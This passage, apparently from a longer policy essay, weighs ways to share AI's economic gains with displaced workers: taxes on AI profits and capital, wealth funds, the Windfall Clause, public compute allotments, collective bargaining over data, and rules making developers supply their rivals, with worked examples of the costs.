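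A larger payment requires much larger profits. Suppose the AI industry earned $1 trillion a year, more than 100 times Anthropic's current profit, and the United States taxed all of it at 25% and divided the revenue equally. The payment would be

$1 trillion × 0.25 ÷ 340 million = $735 per person.

| Case | Profit the US can tax | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| All the profit is taxable | $1 trillion | $735 |
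| Half the profit escapes US tax | $500 billion | $368 |
| Competition removes 80% of the profit | $200 billion | $147 |
| Both | $100 billion | $74 |

The $250 billion in the first row would come to about $30 for each person in the world. To pay every American $12,000 a year at the same tax rate, the US government would need $16 trillion of taxable AI profit, more than a tenth of world output.

The money that competition removes from the third row goes to customers through lower prices, but they are not necessarily the people who lost their jobs. In the earlier example of 5,000 claims clerks, a monopoly developer made $170 million a year. A 25% tax on that would raise $42.5 million, enough to pay each clerk $8,500. If developers competed and sold the model at cost, the tax would raise nothing. Insurance customers would gain $270 million, and the clerks would get only cheaper insurance.

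A tax on all income from capital would be a more reliable source of revenue, because the owners of chips, land and power stations would still earn a return even if AI developers made no unusual profits. In Restrepo's model, most income eventually goes to owners of compute. However, taxing that return discourages building data centres, so a high rate could slow the growth meant to pay for the transfers. A value-added tax is harder to escape because companies pay it where their customers are. But everyone who buys things bears it, including displaced workers, so the transfers would have to be large enough to offset what the tax takes from them.

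### Taxing a company that sells everywhere

The second row of the table could easily be too optimistic. A company can hold its patents in a low-tax country and have its other offices pay to use them, which moves profit out of the places where its customers live. It can also spend so much on data centres and research that it reports little profit for years. In 2025, Congress made that easier by letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research.

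Sharing the gains across borders is even harder. If an American model replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government loses income tax, while most of the developer's profit is earned elsewhere. Several countries taxed earlier internet companies on their local revenue instead of their profit. Canada had such a tax but dropped it in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. More than 140 countries had also agreed on a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main rules.

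A country that hosts AI companies has the best chance of taxing them, and it may have little interest in sharing the money. Countries without such companies could tax purchases of AI services, but they would risk American retaliation.

Politicians and AI companies have proposed several taxes. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. The same month, Anthropic published policy ideas from outside economists, including taxes on compute or tokens and a larger role for value-added tax.

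### Public funds and private promises

A wealth fund gives the public a stake in companies, so people gain when those companies rise in value, even if they report no profit. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. At Anthropic's offering price, the company's first contribution would be $37.5 billion, or about $110 per American.

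OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 and proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, but the order did not itself create one. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that August.

Congress has passed one law that spreads share ownership directly. Under the 2025 tax act, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track American stocks. At 6% a year, the deposit would grow to about $2,850 by the child's eighteenth birthday, but the accounts don't help workers who lose their jobs before then.

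A wealth fund also gives the government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. If pensions or dividends depended on Anthropic's share price, politicians might hesitate to block a dangerous model or help a competitor. The fund could give up its votes to keep politicians out of the company's decisions, but that would leave the founders with all the control they have now.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit by contract to give away part of any profit above an extremely high threshold, measured as a share of world output. While nobody knows which company will win, signing costs each one little in expectation because it will probably never have to pay. Signing would cost a company much more once it had won.

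Suppose a company promises to share 20% of any profit it earns above a threshold of 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. At today's profits, no AI company would owe anything. A company could also stay below the threshold by splitting itself up, reinvesting its earnings or paying more to suppliers it partly owned. A company that earned enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to ignore a court order to pay.

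OpenAI's history shows that a company can change a promise to share its profits before it has made them. From 2019, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised the rest to its nonprofit. When it reorganised in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake instead. The stake has value even if profits stay far too low to have reached the cap, but if profits become enormous, the nonprofit will get less than it would have under the cap.

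Anthropic's founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their stock, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. If the fund spent 4% of that each year, it would give away $2.8 billion, or 34 cents per person worldwide. That money could do a great deal if concentrated on a few good causes, but it couldn't replace lost wages.

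### A public allotment of compute

A cash payment doesn't help much if the best models are rationed. The journalist James O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly reaches his usage limit, sometimes losing access for days. The next plan costs $100 a month. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) worries that if AI agents come to manage people's money or argue with the government over their benefits, people who can pay for more compute will get more done.

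In 2024, Altman suggested "universal basic compute," in which everyone would receive a share of the computing power that runs a future model and could use it, sell it or donate it. The $735 from the tax example would buy about six of the jobs priced earlier, in which Mythos 5.2 reads ten million tokens and writes one million.

An allotment of compute helps people who have a use for it, such as someone starting a business. A displaced clerk might sell it, in which case cash would have helped just as much. Time on a public computer gives access to open-weight models, but developers of closed models would have to agree, or be forced, to make theirs available. Vetting rules would still apply, so nobody could use the allotment to get around Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity.

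Existing public programmes mostly serve researchers. California's SB 53 provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and report by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for public research capacity in Europe so that universities can check companies' claims without depending on them. This would make AI companies easier to scrutinise, but most workers would not benefit directly.

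### Bargaining over data

AI companies need information from other people, which gives those people some bargaining power if they act together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever is large enough to collect and exploit it.

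If 1,000 local newspapers cover much the same events, an AI company loses little when one of them refuses to sell its articles, so it can offer each of them almost nothing. If all 1,000 refuse together, the company loses its supply of local news and has to negotiate. Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to bargain for such groups over payment, permitted uses and reporting. They also want researchers to develop better ways to measure how much a dataset improves a model, so that both sides know what the data is worth.

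Competition law can get in the way of joint bargaining, because independent businesses that agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask governments for "safe harbor" rules defining which joint negotiations are allowed. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the AI companies' political influence. They also don't think open models would make bargaining unnecessary, because closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from open ones.

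Selling as a coalition works best for new information that a company can't get elsewhere. A coalition can't take back articles that models have already learned from, and each member is tempted to leave and sell separately. The buyer may also refuse to buy. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so the settlement is weak evidence of what authors could demand from a company that buys one copy of each book.

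The clerk's position is weaker still, because the records of past claims belong to the insurer. Clerks would have to bargain through a union over how the insurer uses those records and who gets the savings. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, made stronger collective bargaining central to its AI programme in October 2025. Marciniak notes that EU law already recognises workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining, and proposes using them to negotiate the introduction of AI at work. Clerks would also need to bargain early, because they can threaten to strike only while the insurer still needs them.

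### Making developers supply their rivals

Competition authorities could require a developer that uses a model in its own products to sell it to rivals on equal terms. If Anthropic opened an insurer, other insurers would get the same model on the same day, at the same speed and price. This would address cut-offs like those Cursor and Windsurf experienced.

American law makes it difficult to order an AI developer to share its models with competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors, partly because forced sharing could discourage investment. The same objection applies to AI, since a developer that had to share every model immediately would have less reason to spend billions on the next one.

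The EU goes further with its Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest app stores, search engines and social networks to give business users fair and non-discriminatory access, though the act has no such rule for AI models. The EU's Data Act also makes it easier to change cloud providers and, from January 2027, bans most switching fees. Marciniak considers competition law necessary but insufficient, because a customer who can choose among several models may still depend on one company's cloud or chips.

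Competition authorities can act quickly. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. But even a few months is a long time if the advantage lasts only two months, so an authority would need standing rules about release dates and prices.

Equal terms don't guarantee a low price. A developer that owns an insurer could charge every insurer, including its own, $20 an hour for a model that costs $3 to run. The fees from its own insurer would stay within the company. Rivals would get access, but the developer would keep the monopoly profit. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the price or make sure another developer had a comparable model.

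If the price did fall, more employers would automate. In the clerks example, selling the model at cost eliminated twice as many jobs as private use did. The lower price would also shrink the profit available to tax, so a government that opened up access this way would need to raise money for the clerks by taxing something other than AI profits, such as spending by the customers whose insurance had become cheaper.
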